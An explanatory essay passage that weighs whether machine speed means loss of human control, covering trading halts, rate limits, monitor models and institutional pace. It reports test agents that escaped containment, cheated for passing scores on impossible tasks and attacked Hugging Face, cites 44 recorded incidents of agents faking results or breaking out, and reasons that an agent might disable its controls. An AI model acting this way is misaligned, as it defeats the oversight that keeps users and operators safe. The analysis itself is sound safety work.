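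Reading all 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would have taken about 580 hours. To keep up, roughly five people would have had to read at any one time, day and night, while the exchange lasted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so it was hard to know where to look. METR's investigators later had over a thousand extremely long records to read, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

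Poor containment and bad goals caused most of the damage. OpenAI's barriers failed, and the agents were trying to cheat to get passing scores, often on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Scale made the attack worse because the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. Speed helped them get from the first message on their main board to the break-in within three days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents breaking out of test environments, faking results or otherwise acting against their users' intentions. Bad goals like these are therefore not unique to one test, though probably few of these incidents were on this scale.

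### Halts, limits and delays

People don't have to match a machine's speed if something else can stop it in time. After the flash crash, US regulators introduced a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. That is long enough for a trader to check whether a price is an error. Even a pause of a few seconds can help. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes one in which customers can still enter, change or cancel orders, so a sensible price can emerge before trading resumes.

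Halts can also fail. The United States already had market-wide halts in 2010, but the fall that day did not trigger them, and the separate pauses at individual firms made matters worse by removing buyers. CME Group (2010) therefore urged regulators to require the same price limits in all share markets. An exchange can enforce a halt because every trade passes through its computers, but no single system can stop all the agents that thousands of companies run on the open internet. Stopping can also be dangerous. A patient may die if a drug pump stops, so the pump needs a safe rate to fall back on.

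Rate limits slow a machine down to a speed that people can check, but the machine then does far less work. Eight reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each refund decision can check 960 an hour. For them to check every decision, the company would have to limit each of its 100 agents to fewer than 10 an hour, about 1 per cent of its normal speed.

Delaying only irreversible decisions leaves people far fewer to check. If one decision in 1,000 is irreversible, the agents make 100 of these an hour, and eight reviewers can spend almost five minutes on each. But it is hard to tell which decisions to delay. Deleting the only copy of a file is clearly irreversible, but most of Knight's 4 million trades would have looked harmless one at a time. A company therefore also needs limits on totals, such as the amount of money an agent can commit in an hour.

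### Machines that check machines

Another option is to have a second model check every decision and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of the bad refund decisions but also flags 1 per cent of the good ones. With 100 bad decisions among the hour's 100,000, the methods compare as follows:

| What people check | Decisions per hour | Reviewers needed | Bad decisions caught |
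|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 833 | 100 |
| A random 1 per cent | 1,000 | 8.3 | 1 on average |
| Whatever the second model flags | 1,094 | 9.1 | 95 |

The company catches 95 times as many bad decisions as it would by random sampling, with roughly the same staff. But about ten out of every eleven decisions that reach the reviewers are fine, so the reviewers may start approving decisions by habit. Five bad decisions still never reach a person.

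A third model helps only if it catches bad decisions that the second misses. If each misses 5 per cent of bad decisions, and their misses are independent, only 0.25 per cent will escape both. But models trained on much the same text may well miss the same ones, in which case the third adds little.

The automatic review system that OpenAI uses in its products was not running during the July tests, but OpenAI reports that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This is encouraging but weak evidence of how well the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI ran it on one it already knew about.

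Some checks don't need a model. Knight could have stopped its losses by comparing the value of its positions with the limit. A fixed rule like this doesn't share the blind spots of the system it checks, but it covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that society will speed up to match its machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the pace depends on how quickly people and organizations adapt their work, which happens most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI, which would keep people in charge of even very capable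 systems.

They also question whether competition always penalizes caution. In the self-driving car industry, Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. Customers and regulators can punish a company for being careless as well as for being slow, though carelessness is easier to punish after a visible car crash than when a company quietly reviews less of its code.

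The results of He and colleagues support part of this view. The company paid for AI tools without a spending limit and still took ten months to approach its target. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in its newer code but by only about 12 per cent in its older code, too little to be statistically significant. But automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement, so an organization can quickly give up checking AI even when it is slow to gain from it.

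A rule isn't enough either. The SEC already required firms like Knight to have controls against erroneous orders, and the compliance deadline had passed more than a year before the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions can set the pace, but whether they do depends on someone making sure the safeguards work.

### What must be added to speed

An airbag controller acts faster than anyone can check, and it saves lives. For speed to lead to a catastrophe, several other things have to go wrong:

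- The machine makes a bad decision, because of an error, an attacker or a harmful goal.
- The machine controls something that can do enormous damage, such as weapons or a power grid.
- The damage grows faster than people or automatic brakes can stop it.
- Nobody can reverse the damage afterwards.

Preventing any one of these is enough to avoid the catastrophe, so people have several chances to stop it. In the flash crash, an automatic brake stopped the fall in the futures market, and cancelling trades undid some of the harm elsewhere. Knight's loss was permanent, but its faulty system could do only financial damage.

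These safeguards do not always fail independently. Knight's faulty code did nothing to keep itself running, but OpenAI's agents had a goal that gave them a reason to get around the barriers. A capable agent with a harmful goal might seek more access and try to disable the controls that could stop it, so one failure could lead to the others. This is a stronger reason than speed alone to fear losing control.

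The fifth premise is therefore false as a general rule. When machines make decisions faster than people can check them, people lose control of the individual decisions, but they can still control the outcome if limits and automatic stops act faster than the harm grows, or if they can undo the harm later. The premise is true where those protections are missing or untested, or where an agent can get around them. Software companies are already checking a smaller share of their code by hand. The attack on Hugging Face shows that people can miss a serious failure even when they have days to stop it.
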